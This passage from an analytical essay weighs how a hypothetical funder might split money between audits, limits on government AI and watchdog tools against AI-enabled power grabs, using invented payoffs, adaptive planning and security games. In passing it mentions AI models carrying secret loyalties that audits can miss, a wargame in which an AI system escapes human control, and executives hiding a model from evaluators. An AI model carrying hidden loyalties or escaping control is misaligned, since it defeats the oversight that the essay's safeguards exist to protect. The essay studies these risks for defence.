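The funder will never be certain, so suppose it gets a signal that points to the true scenario 70% of the time and to each of the other two 15% of the time. When the signal points to a company takeover, audits have an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × (−4) + 0.15 × 1 = 6.55. Limits are worth 5.60 when it points to an executive takeover, and watchdog tools 3.55 when it points to gradual entrenchment. The average is 5.23, so waiting pays only if the delay destroys less than 43% of the effect. A worse signal leaves less room for delay:

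| How often the signal is right | Expected value of waiting, before any loss from delay | Loss at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.83 | 22% |
| 70% | 5.23 | 43% |
| 90% | 6.63 | 55% |
| 100% | 7.33 | 59% |

Waiting also brings back the risk of backfire. One time in ten, a funder following the 70% signal would buy audits during an executive takeover or limits during a company takeover.

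Holding back only part of the budget reduces this danger. Suppose delay cuts every effect, good or bad, by 30%, and the funder spends 60% of its budget on watchdog tools now and keeps 40% until the signal arrives. The expected value is 3.27, and even if the funder then buys audits during an executive takeover, the total payoff is still just above zero. Holding back the whole budget has a higher expected value, 3.66, but the same mistake would add 2.8 points of risk.

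If the signal is right only half the time, the 40% reserve would lower the expected value to 2.87, and the funder should spend everything now. A better signal can make a reserve worth keeping. Watchdog tools therefore have a benefit that the decision table leaves out, because reporters who can search procurement records help the funder learn which scenario it is in.

The loss from delay may be sudden rather than gradual. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that closing borders works best at the start of an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. They think AI could be similar, and that a measure that would have worked if adopted on limited information could fail if officials wait for good information. For example, limits on government AI might lose little of their value over two years of delay, then lose all of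 it in the month a president takes control of the courts.

### Planning a sequence of decisions

*Dynamic Adaptive Planning* (Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel, 2019) describes one of the methods planners have developed for this kind of problem. Planners start with an initial plan and a definition of success, then ask what could make the plan fail. They protect it against some weaknesses immediately. They might limit the damage from an event that may never happen, as a driver does by buying insurance, or try to change outside conditions, as a company does by advertising.

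For the remaining weaknesses, they choose signposts, which are observable events or quantities. Each signpost has a trigger, the level at which they will act. They prepare the responses in advance, including any studies, designs and political or financial support. If a signpost reaches its trigger, they adjust the plan, or reconsider all of it if its basic assumptions have failed.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, focuses on the order of decisions. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, such as a one-metre rise in sea level, and which measures could then replace it. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map. Some switches between measures are expensive or impossible, because one measure can rule out another.

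The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, uses an adaptive plan to protect London from tidal floods. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review indicators of change every five years and update the plan every ten. The ten indicators range from sea level to the people and property on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021).

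The plan's biggest decision concerns the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that close against high tides. The gates will have to close more often as the sea rises, and the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that frequent closures would prevent proper maintenance. The agency has not chosen among its seven options for the future. Meanwhile, the *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding the land that later defences would need.

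The first full review, published in 2023, changed several dates, as the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains. On current projections, the chosen option has to be working by 2070. To leave time for planning, approval and construction, the agency now intends to decide by 2040 instead of 2050. It also brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The original plan had favoured two options, but the review found that the costs and benefits of all the options were now much closer, so the agency kept them all open. The agency has kept monitoring and revising the plan for over a decade, but it hasn't yet had to make the most expensive choice.

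The same arithmetic gives a last date for any option:

last date to decide = date the safeguard must be working − time needed to put it in place

For the hypothetical funder, that date may come before any obvious sign of trouble. Once officials ignore the courts, for example, new limits on the government's use of AI would come too late, because nobody would enforce those either. The funder needs a signpost that appears much sooner.

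Dutch water planners have a similar difficulty. Bloemen and colleagues (2019), in *DMDU into Practice*, report that river flows vary so much naturally that confirming that climate change had raised peak flows could take three to four decades of measurements. Researchers have suggested watching for lower summer flows in the Rhine as an earlier sign. Near Nijmegen, the authorities built a river bypass before climate change made it necessary, because the city might otherwise have expanded onto the land needed for the bypass.

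### Which purchases can wait

How long a safeguard takes to put in place, and how easily the funder can undo it, matter as much as its payoff. The times in this table are rough guesses:

| Purchase | Time needed | Can the funder undo it? | When to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and procurement rules | Years | Only with difficulty once they are in force | Draft now, decide later whether to campaign |
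| Agreements giving auditors access | A year or more | Yes, if they have an end date | Now |
| The audits themselves | Months, once auditors have staff and access | Yes, though auditors can't unlearn what they saw | Mostly from the reserve |
| Watchdog tools | Months | Not once others have copied the software | Now, starting with a few trusted users |

Laws are the hardest safeguards to schedule. They take so long to pass that the funder should start early, but they are difficult to repeal, and limits backfire in a takeover by a company. Lawyers can draft a bill, and engineers can test whether AI follows the law, without committing anyone to pass the bill. The bill can also include an expiry date.

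This kind of preparation can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose that without it, delay halves every effect. Waiting for the 70% signal is then worth 2.62, less than buying watchdog tools now. But if the funder spends 20% of its budget now on draft laws and access agreements, and this reduces the loss from delay to 20%, the remaining money is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 5.23 = 3.35, even if the preparation achieves nothing else.

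If the forecasts of November 2026 are roughly right, a law that takes three years may come too late even if drafting starts immediately. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, expect governments to be too slow to manage these risks alone. They suggest that large buyers, investors and insurers put safety conditions into their contracts and checks, which the law already allows. A funder could pay for template contract terms, though these would do little to restrain a head of government.

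### Signposts for each scenario

A useful signpost appears early, and someone outside the group gaining power can see it. The hypothetical funder might start with these:

| Scenario | Signpost | Who could see it | Who could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takeover | A few insiders have unmonitored use of a model far stronger than any the company has released | Security staff, evaluators working inside the company | Senior executives |
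| Company takeover | The company ends outside evaluators' access to its strongest models | The evaluators | Executives, using confidentiality agreements |
| Executive takeover | The government and an AI company make a secret agreement | Lawyers and procurement officials, perhaps a legislative committee | Both parties, by classifying it |
| Executive takeover | The government merges civilian records with military or police systems | Civil servants, contractors | The executive |
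| Gradual entrenchment | A few AI companies pay a large share of all taxes | Anyone who reads the public accounts | Almost nobody |
| Gradual entrenchment | Ministries can no longer function without one supplier | Spending auditors, rival suppliers | The supplier and the officials who chose it |

Exclusive access belongs near the top because it can come before the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe. Once an executive has planted those loyalties, others may be unable to detect them.

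Some warning signs don't show who is behind the danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a foreign enemy, people at the companies that build an automated army, or leaders already in office could all use that army to seize power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* lists centralised mass data and the merging of administrative and military infrastructure among the features that enable authoritarianism, in democracies as well as autocracies. A secret agreement is consistent with a takeover by either a president or a company, since the two might be working together. The funder could plan to respond to that signpost by dividing the reserve between audits and limits.

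The funder can estimate how much a signpost should change its probabilities. Suppose that unmonitored access would occur in 80% of company takeovers and in 40% of cases in each of the other two scenarios (invented figures). If the funder began with equal probabilities for the three scenarios, seeing unmonitored access would raise the probability of a company takeover from 33% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 50%, which is above the 39% break-even point for audits. But if executives planning a takeover hid the access half the time, and other companies never did, the funder would see it in 40% of cases in every scenario, and seeing it would leave the probability at 33%.

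The funder can therefore also treat a loss of visibility as a signpost. A company that shuts out its evaluators may only be protecting trade secrets, but it can't easily hide the loss of access from them. The funder could ask evaluators to publish a short statement each quarter confirming that they still have access, and investigate if a statement is missing.

### What crisis exercises found

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some idea of what people miss when they haven't prepared. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. In each two-hour exercise, a group advises the US government on an imaginary AI crisis, often by playing senior national security officials. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

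*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and water systems and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first the players didn't know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against further Chinese action around Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for a way to trace such attacks quickly. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They wanted secure communications, backup systems and a private channel to Beijing as well, all of which are hard to improvise.

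For the hypothetical funder, audits and limits also depend on identifying the right culprit, while watchdog tools are worth funding in any case.

A second scenario, from another *Infinite Potential* report, is closer to power concentration. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times. In it, an American company says it has built AGI and asks for direct government support, while China pursues its own $200 billion programme. The players had to judge whether the claim was true, and stressed the need for a framework for dealing with such firms. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass normal government procedures.

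A hurried deal of this sort could begin an executive takeover, even if everyone involved was sincerely worried about China. A funder could pay in advance for someone to draft standard terms for emergency agreements, including which legislators must be told, whose orders the AI follows and when the arrangement ends. Officials short of time might adopt a good draft if one already existed.

In a later *Infinite Potential* report on a third scenario, about AI-made viruses, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that the 119 participants gave biological surveillance and early warning the highest priority. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says its research commonly finds that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The exercises show what experienced people felt they lacked, but not whether having it would have changed the outcome. Smith and colleagues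 suggest testing this by giving future players some of the missing capabilities.

### Why people ignore triggers

A well-chosen trigger only helps if someone acts on it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that AI companies resist precise triggers because they reduce managers' discretion and expose their trade-offs. Companies prefer rules they can interpret later, since false alarms damage credibility and missed signals let harm build up. Monitoring also needs money and skilled staff every year, and without them it declines into occasional check-ins that provide no warning. A foundation's board could easily behave the same way.

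Bloemen and colleagues add that decision makers are tempted "in calm times" to postpone demanding decisions whose benefits are distant and uncertain. Each improvement to an existing system also makes it harder to leave. A funder that has spent five years building watchdog tools will have staff and grantees who would lose out if it switched to audits.

Vague goals make delay easier. Dutch planners had to suspend work on timing their freshwater measures because the policy goals weren't precise enough to show when a measure had failed. Kolt and colleagues notice a similar gap in AI regulation. The EU can change which systems count as high-risk under its AI Act, but it is unclear what information would lead it to do so. They don't consider this entirely a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every situation.

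The carbon tax and subsidy study described earlier shows how specific a rule can be. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert's 2019 account of the study, describes a subsidy that ends permanently if the new technology reaches a set market share, or if it fails to reach a lower share after a set number of years. The study did not examine how a legislature could make later ones follow such rules.

A private funder can bind itself more easily than a legislature can. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans, stating what would make them act, what they would do and how much they would spend. They could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act. The hypothetical funder could do something similar by placing its reserve with an independent trustee under these terms:

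- If two independent evaluators report that a leading AI company has denied them access to a model it already uses internally, the trustee pays the reserve to named audit teams within 30 days.
- The board can stop the payment only by publishing its reasons within that time.
- If no trigger has occurred after 18 months, the trustee spends the reserve on watchdog tools.

The board's right to object protects the funder against false alarms, and requiring the board to publish its reasons discourages it from objecting just to avoid a difficult decision. The deadline prevents the reserve from sitting unused for years. It should fall while the money can still do some good, so the funder has to move it earlier if AI advances faster than expected.

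Commitments would be more useful if several funders made them together. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avert a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate, because each expected too little from the others. Two funders who exchanged plans could agree that one would pay for audits and the other for limits, and each would know what the other was waiting for. Mengesha thinks such openness could help considerably even without legal force, but the registry is still only a proposal.

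## Opponents who adapt and futures nobody listed

Funders who publish their plans can coordinate better, but anyone plotting a takeover can also read those plans. Suppose the hypothetical funder announces that its reserve will pay for audits if a leading AI company shuts evaluators out of its strongest model. An executive who wants to avoid the audits could give evaluators access to that model and do the important work on a second model hidden from them.

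The decision table can't represent this response, because each scenario in it unfolds the same way whatever the funder buys. It also leaves out every future except the three scenarios. The funder should divide its money differently if its purchases can change how a scenario unfolds, and considering other futures makes it harder to say whether any safeguard does good at all.

### Chance and choice

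Decision theorists call a choice like the funder's a game against nature. A farmer plays one when deciding whether to plant a crop that needs rain, since the weather doesn't depend on what the farmer plants. Burglars do respond to what homeowners choose, because they look for houses without alarms.

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether the threat is chance or an opponent. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the two cases for a defender protecting a set of sites, assuming the benefit is proportional to the spending. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent. Neither approach matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

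Researchers study such opponents with security games, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker picks one target to strike. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines the usual version, in which the defender first sets the probability that each target is guarded. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then strikes where the expected gain is highest. The defender therefore judges each plan by the attacker's best reply to it. A fixed timetable would reveal the unguarded targets, so the defender randomises. Los Angeles International Airport has used a system of this kind to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used another to assign marshals to flights.

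A game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Xu (2016) notes in *The Mysteries of Security Games* that the standard ways of solving such a game all give the defender the same payoff, which is the best it can guarantee against the most damaging attack. The funder's problem is roughly zero-sum, since a plotter wants the lasting control that the funder wants to prevent.

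### The least defended route

Suppose that without the funder's money, somebody who attempts a company takeover has a 20% chance of gaining lasting control, and somebody who attempts an executive takeover has a 16% chance. Gradual entrenchment, if it is under way, has a 12% chance of becoming lasting. These are new invented figures, lower overall than the starting risks used earlier. Subtracting the payoffs in the decision table gives the risk that remains after each purchase:

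| Purchase | Company takeover | Executive takeover | Gradual entrenchment | Highest remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 16% | 12% | 20% |
| Company audits | 10% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Government limits | 22% | 8% | 10% | 22% |
| Watchdog tools | 17% | 14% | 8% | 17% |
| Seven twelfths audits, five twelfths limits | 15% | 15% | 10.6% | 15% |

If the funder bought only audits, a plotter who could attempt either takeover would still have a 20% chance of success. The company route would become much harder, but the plotter could switch to the executive route. Dividing the money between audits and limits would give the plotter a 15% chance on either route.

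No other division of the budget has a lower worst-case risk. The average remaining risk across the two takeovers is 15% with audits, 15% with limits and 15.5% with watchdog tools. Any mixture therefore averages at least 15%, so at least one takeover must have a 15% chance or more.

The split is useful only because the plotter can choose which takeover to attempt. If a coin toss decided, audits alone would leave an average risk of 15%, the same as the split. Against a plotter who checks the safeguards before choosing, audits alone leave a risk of 20%.

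Maximin on payoffs raises the smallest gain, whereas this calculation lowers the highest remaining risk. The maximin mixture found earlier takes 2.76 points off the risk in every scenario, but it leaves a company takeover with a 17.2% chance of success. The new split focuses on the highest remaining risk, so it takes only one point off the risk of an executive takeover. The right split depends on the starting risks. With the earlier figures of 40%, 20% and 10%, the funder would spend everything on audits.

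In standard security games, Korzhyk and colleagues assume that guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Audits violate this assumption because they make the other takeover easier. A funder who thinks of safeguards as guards at different doors will miss this, and may believe that extra spending can do no harm.

### Who can switch routes

The calculation suits deliberate seizures of power, especially by people with access to both routes. A president allied with the head of an AI company could work through the ministries or the company's models, whichever faced less resistance. The president could also use both at once, which the simple model doesn't allow. Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's best plan against an attacker who watches first is often no longer a best reply when both sides move at the same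 time.

Most plotters have less choice. A chief executive with no friends in government can't easily become commander-in-chief, and a president may have no way into a company's research team. They can adapt mostly within a single column. If auditors search for secret loyalties, the executive might avoid planting any and rely on exclusive access to the best model. The score of 10 for audits should allow for such changes of plan, and a judge who assumed the plotter would carry on as planned will have set it too high.

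Gradual entrenchment fits the calculation badly because nobody plans it. If its starting risk were 30%, it would have the highest remaining risk whatever the funder bought, and the funder would spend its whole budget on watchdog tools, as though an opponent had studied its grants and decided to entrench gradually. Gradual entrenchment needs an ordinary probability instead. Suppose the original starting risks apply, and the threat is equally likely to be gradual entrenchment or a plotter free to choose either takeover. The funder should then put 77% of its budget into watchdog tools and 23% into audits, which leaves an overall risk of 12.0%, compared with 12.8% for the split between audits and limits.

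There is some evidence that attackers switch. Using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. Public Safety Canada, a government department, also reports that the detectors reduced hijackings and may have pushed terrorists towards other attacks. But Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, point to a long line of crime research in which switching depends on the details of the offence. Prevention often reduces crime even at places it wasn't meant to protect.

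The shift from classic coups to executives who enlarge their own powers doesn't show that opponents adapted to better defences against coups, though it may look like another example. If better defences did cause the shift, they may still have been worthwhile, because a payoff counts only lasting control, and Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, considers the newer forms of backsliding easier to reverse.

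### Forecasts that opponents can read

An opponent who adapts can also make a good forecast useless. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker reads the ranking and chooses the middle one, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail. As a result, the two attacks the experts ranked as most likely have no chance of happening.

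Keeping the forecast secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, a terrorist can attack one of two ports. An attack has a 30% chance of succeeding at port A and a 60% chance at port B. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both.

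Suppose an attack on Port B, which looks like the obvious target, has a 40% chance of failing, and the attacker can find out beforehand whether it would. If it would, the attacker goes to Port A instead. Defending only B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while defending both saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000. Brown and Cox advise defenders to list the sets of probabilities for the attacker's actions that are consistent with what they know, rather than rely on a single set, and to choose the defence whose highest expected loss across those sets is smallest.

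Strong defences can deter people who know about them, so a funder that hid everything could lose some deterrence. If the attacker could research both ports, the chance of any attack would fall from 100% to 72%, because the attacker would sometimes learn that neither attack would work. It would make sense to announce that auditors visit every leading AI company, while keeping the dates and some of the tests secret. The published trigger for the reserve reveals too much, because an executive can see exactly what to avoid. The trustee could keep a second, private trigger.

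### Futures nobody can describe

The funder has already asked critics to describe futures in which its safeguards would do badly, but critics can only describe futures they can imagine. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that futures nobody has imagined could determine whether an action does good or harm. DiGiovanni argued this in a 2025 series on the Effective Altruism Forum and restated it in *Cluelessness* (2026).

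Unawareness means that many possible consequences haven't occurred to anyone in much detail, or at all. When a funder labels a column "gradual entrenchment", that column covers a huge range of futures, some much worse than others, and the funder can describe only a few of them. Other futures don't fit in any of the columns.

DiGiovanni's argument has three premises. First, a person can prefer one action because it does more good overall, counting everyone affected however distant, only if they have reason to expect that an ideally informed and rational version of themselves would judge its consequences better. Second, if their grasp of the consequences is too coarse, they can't say what that judgement would be without filling in the details arbitrarily. Third, everyone's grasp is that coarse when the consequences stretch across the whole future. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the overall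 good gives nobody a reason to prefer any action, including doing nothing, to any other.

If this is right, expected value can't settle whether a safeguard does good, because the calculation produces a wide range of values and usually neither of two options is better across the whole range. This differs from a tie, because slightly improving one option would break a tie but here still leaves neither option better.

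A robustness test has the same limit, since it varies only the quantities somebody thought to include. The funder's 25 futures for watchdog tools differed only in the enforcement of court rulings and the copying of software. If the tools could fail in some third way, all 25 results would be misleading.

The series uses work on keeping AI systems under human control as its case study. One worry is that this work could help malevolent people lock in their own values. In a related example with invented numbers, a project moves ten percentage points of probability from a takeover by rogue AI to a future run by benevolent people, and one point from rogue AI to a future run by malevolent people. The benevolent future is worth 70 to 75 units, the rogue AI future 40 to 65 and the malevolent future 0 to 30. At the most favourable values, the project improves the future by 3.4 units. At the least favourable,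 it gains 0.1 × (70 − 65) = 0.5 and loses 0.01 × (65 − 0) = 0.65, so it does slightly more harm than good, even though the order of the three outcomes is never in doubt.

The funder has the reverse problem, because its payoffs measure only power concentration. A rule requiring several suppliers of military AI might make a coup harder but also bring in more developers, some of them careless, and so make it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. The table would not include this harm.

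### Two ways to be wrong about audits

DiGiovanni's short note *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (2025) separates two claims that people often conflate. An intervention has outcome robustness if changing its target in the intended direction would do good overall. It has implementation robustness if it really does change the target in that direction, without side effects that outweigh the benefit. "Robust" here means that the case for the intervention doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate. This is a stricter requirement than meeting a stated standard in many simulated futures.

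Audits are meant to reduce the number of AI models with secret loyalties. Outcome robustness would fail if some of those loyalties were restraining an abusive government, as with the hidden switch in Hadshar's example.

Auditing models for secret loyalties could backfire even if every such loyalty were harmful. Auditors might approve a model after missing its loyalty. Ministries that would otherwise have been cautious might then install it everywhere, leaving more compromised systems in use than if nobody had audited it. Or the audits might find every loyalty but strengthen an abusive president.

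DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one kind of robustness and assume they have checked both. The −4 for audits reflects the danger of strengthening a president. The false approval should lower the 10 in the company takeover column, but judges could easily overlook it because they were asked about audits that work.

### What the funder can reply

One answer is for the funder to claim only that audits make two things more likely: that someone will find a secret loyalty within five years, and that the country will still have fair elections in ten. It doesn't have to show that audits improve the whole future. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare options when they pursue local aims, understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases before. But if AI transforms society within a decade, experience from earlier decades may be a poor guide even for these near-term claims.

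The funder can also appeal to reasons other than the overall good, and DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't affect those. Someone might defend constitutional government because citizens owe it to one another, or because a coup would wrong people who are alive now. These are respectable reasons to pay for audits, but they don't support the claim that audits are the best use of the money for humanity as a whole.

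Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, offer a formal version of the narrower claim. Their rule is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about and decide based on the rest. It can produce circular rankings, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, though they argue that a natural extension of the rule prevents anyone from exploiting this over a series of choices. The rule also favours helping people soon over shaping the distant future. A comment on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a Forum post, suggests that work on AI risk might then rank below the best animal welfare projects, so a funder who uses the rule to defend its safeguards could find that the rule supports funding something else.

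Reversible steps are attractive because the funder can stop them if an unexpected harm appears. Watchdog tools can't be recalled once others have copied them, so although they have the best worst-case payoff in the table, they are also among the riskiest safeguards if the table leaves something out.

Money kept for surprises should not be tied to any listed scenario. Suppose a funder holds back 10% of its budget, and there is a 25% chance that something unforeseen happens. If nothing does, it spends the money on watchdog tools, which are by then 30% less effective because of the delay. Suppose also that spending a whole budget on the tools now would be worth 3 points whether or not the unforeseen happens. Holding the reserve then does better on average than spending everything now if a whole budget spent on responding to the surprise would be worth more than 5.7 points. DiGiovanni would object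 that nobody can justify the 25%, and that saving has hidden drawbacks. For example, other funders might also hold money back and leave an urgent project unfunded. These objections count more against a large reserve than a small one.

The wider debate is unsettled. *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that a contest for criticisms of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning entries but had not significantly changed their minds. A prize of up to $50,000 for a more decisive answer remains open.

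The essay by Magnus Vinding, which shared second place, is the most useful for a funder. Vinding objects to a rule under which a single dissenting set of probabilities makes two options incomparable, and proposes measuring how strongly the evidence favours one of them:

degree of preference = (difference between the midpoints of the two ranges) ÷ (sum of half the width of each range)

When each of the funder's three scenarios had at least a 20% chance, watchdog tools had an expected value between 2.6 and 3.4, and audits between −0.2 and 5.4. The midpoints are 3.0 and 2.6. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by 3.2, the sum of half of each range's width, gives the tools a lead of 0.125. This is a weak preference, since the ranges overlap until the lead reaches 1. One judge doubted that the measure would help in practice, because the ends of the ranges are so vague. Vinding also suggests doing research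 and building up flexible resources, which fits a funder that keeps some money uncommitted.

### Signs that "robust" means little

Unawareness affects some analyses more than others, though none escapes it, and an outsider can often tell which are most exposed. A shared background among all the judges is a bad sign. Five engineers may score audits almost identically because none of them has worked for a government that abused its inspectors, and their narrow range of scores would look like certainty.

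A table with no negative cells is also suspicious, because people who design a safeguard usually spend much more time thinking about how it could help than about who else could use it. The hypothetical funder recorded backfires for audits and limits but none for watchdog tools, which most of its rules recommend, so it should ask a sceptic to score that row again.

The last sign is that adding one scenario changes the choice. Suppose the funder adds the route it left out, in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, again with invented scores. Audits score 3 because they might expose spies inside AI companies, limits score −3 because they slow the democracies down, and watchdog tools score −1 because the autocracy copies them. If the four scenarios are equally likely, audits average 2.5 and watchdog tools 2, so audits replace watchdog tools as the choice. Watchdog tools are still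 the choice under maximin and minimax regret, but the funder can no longer say they help in every scenario.
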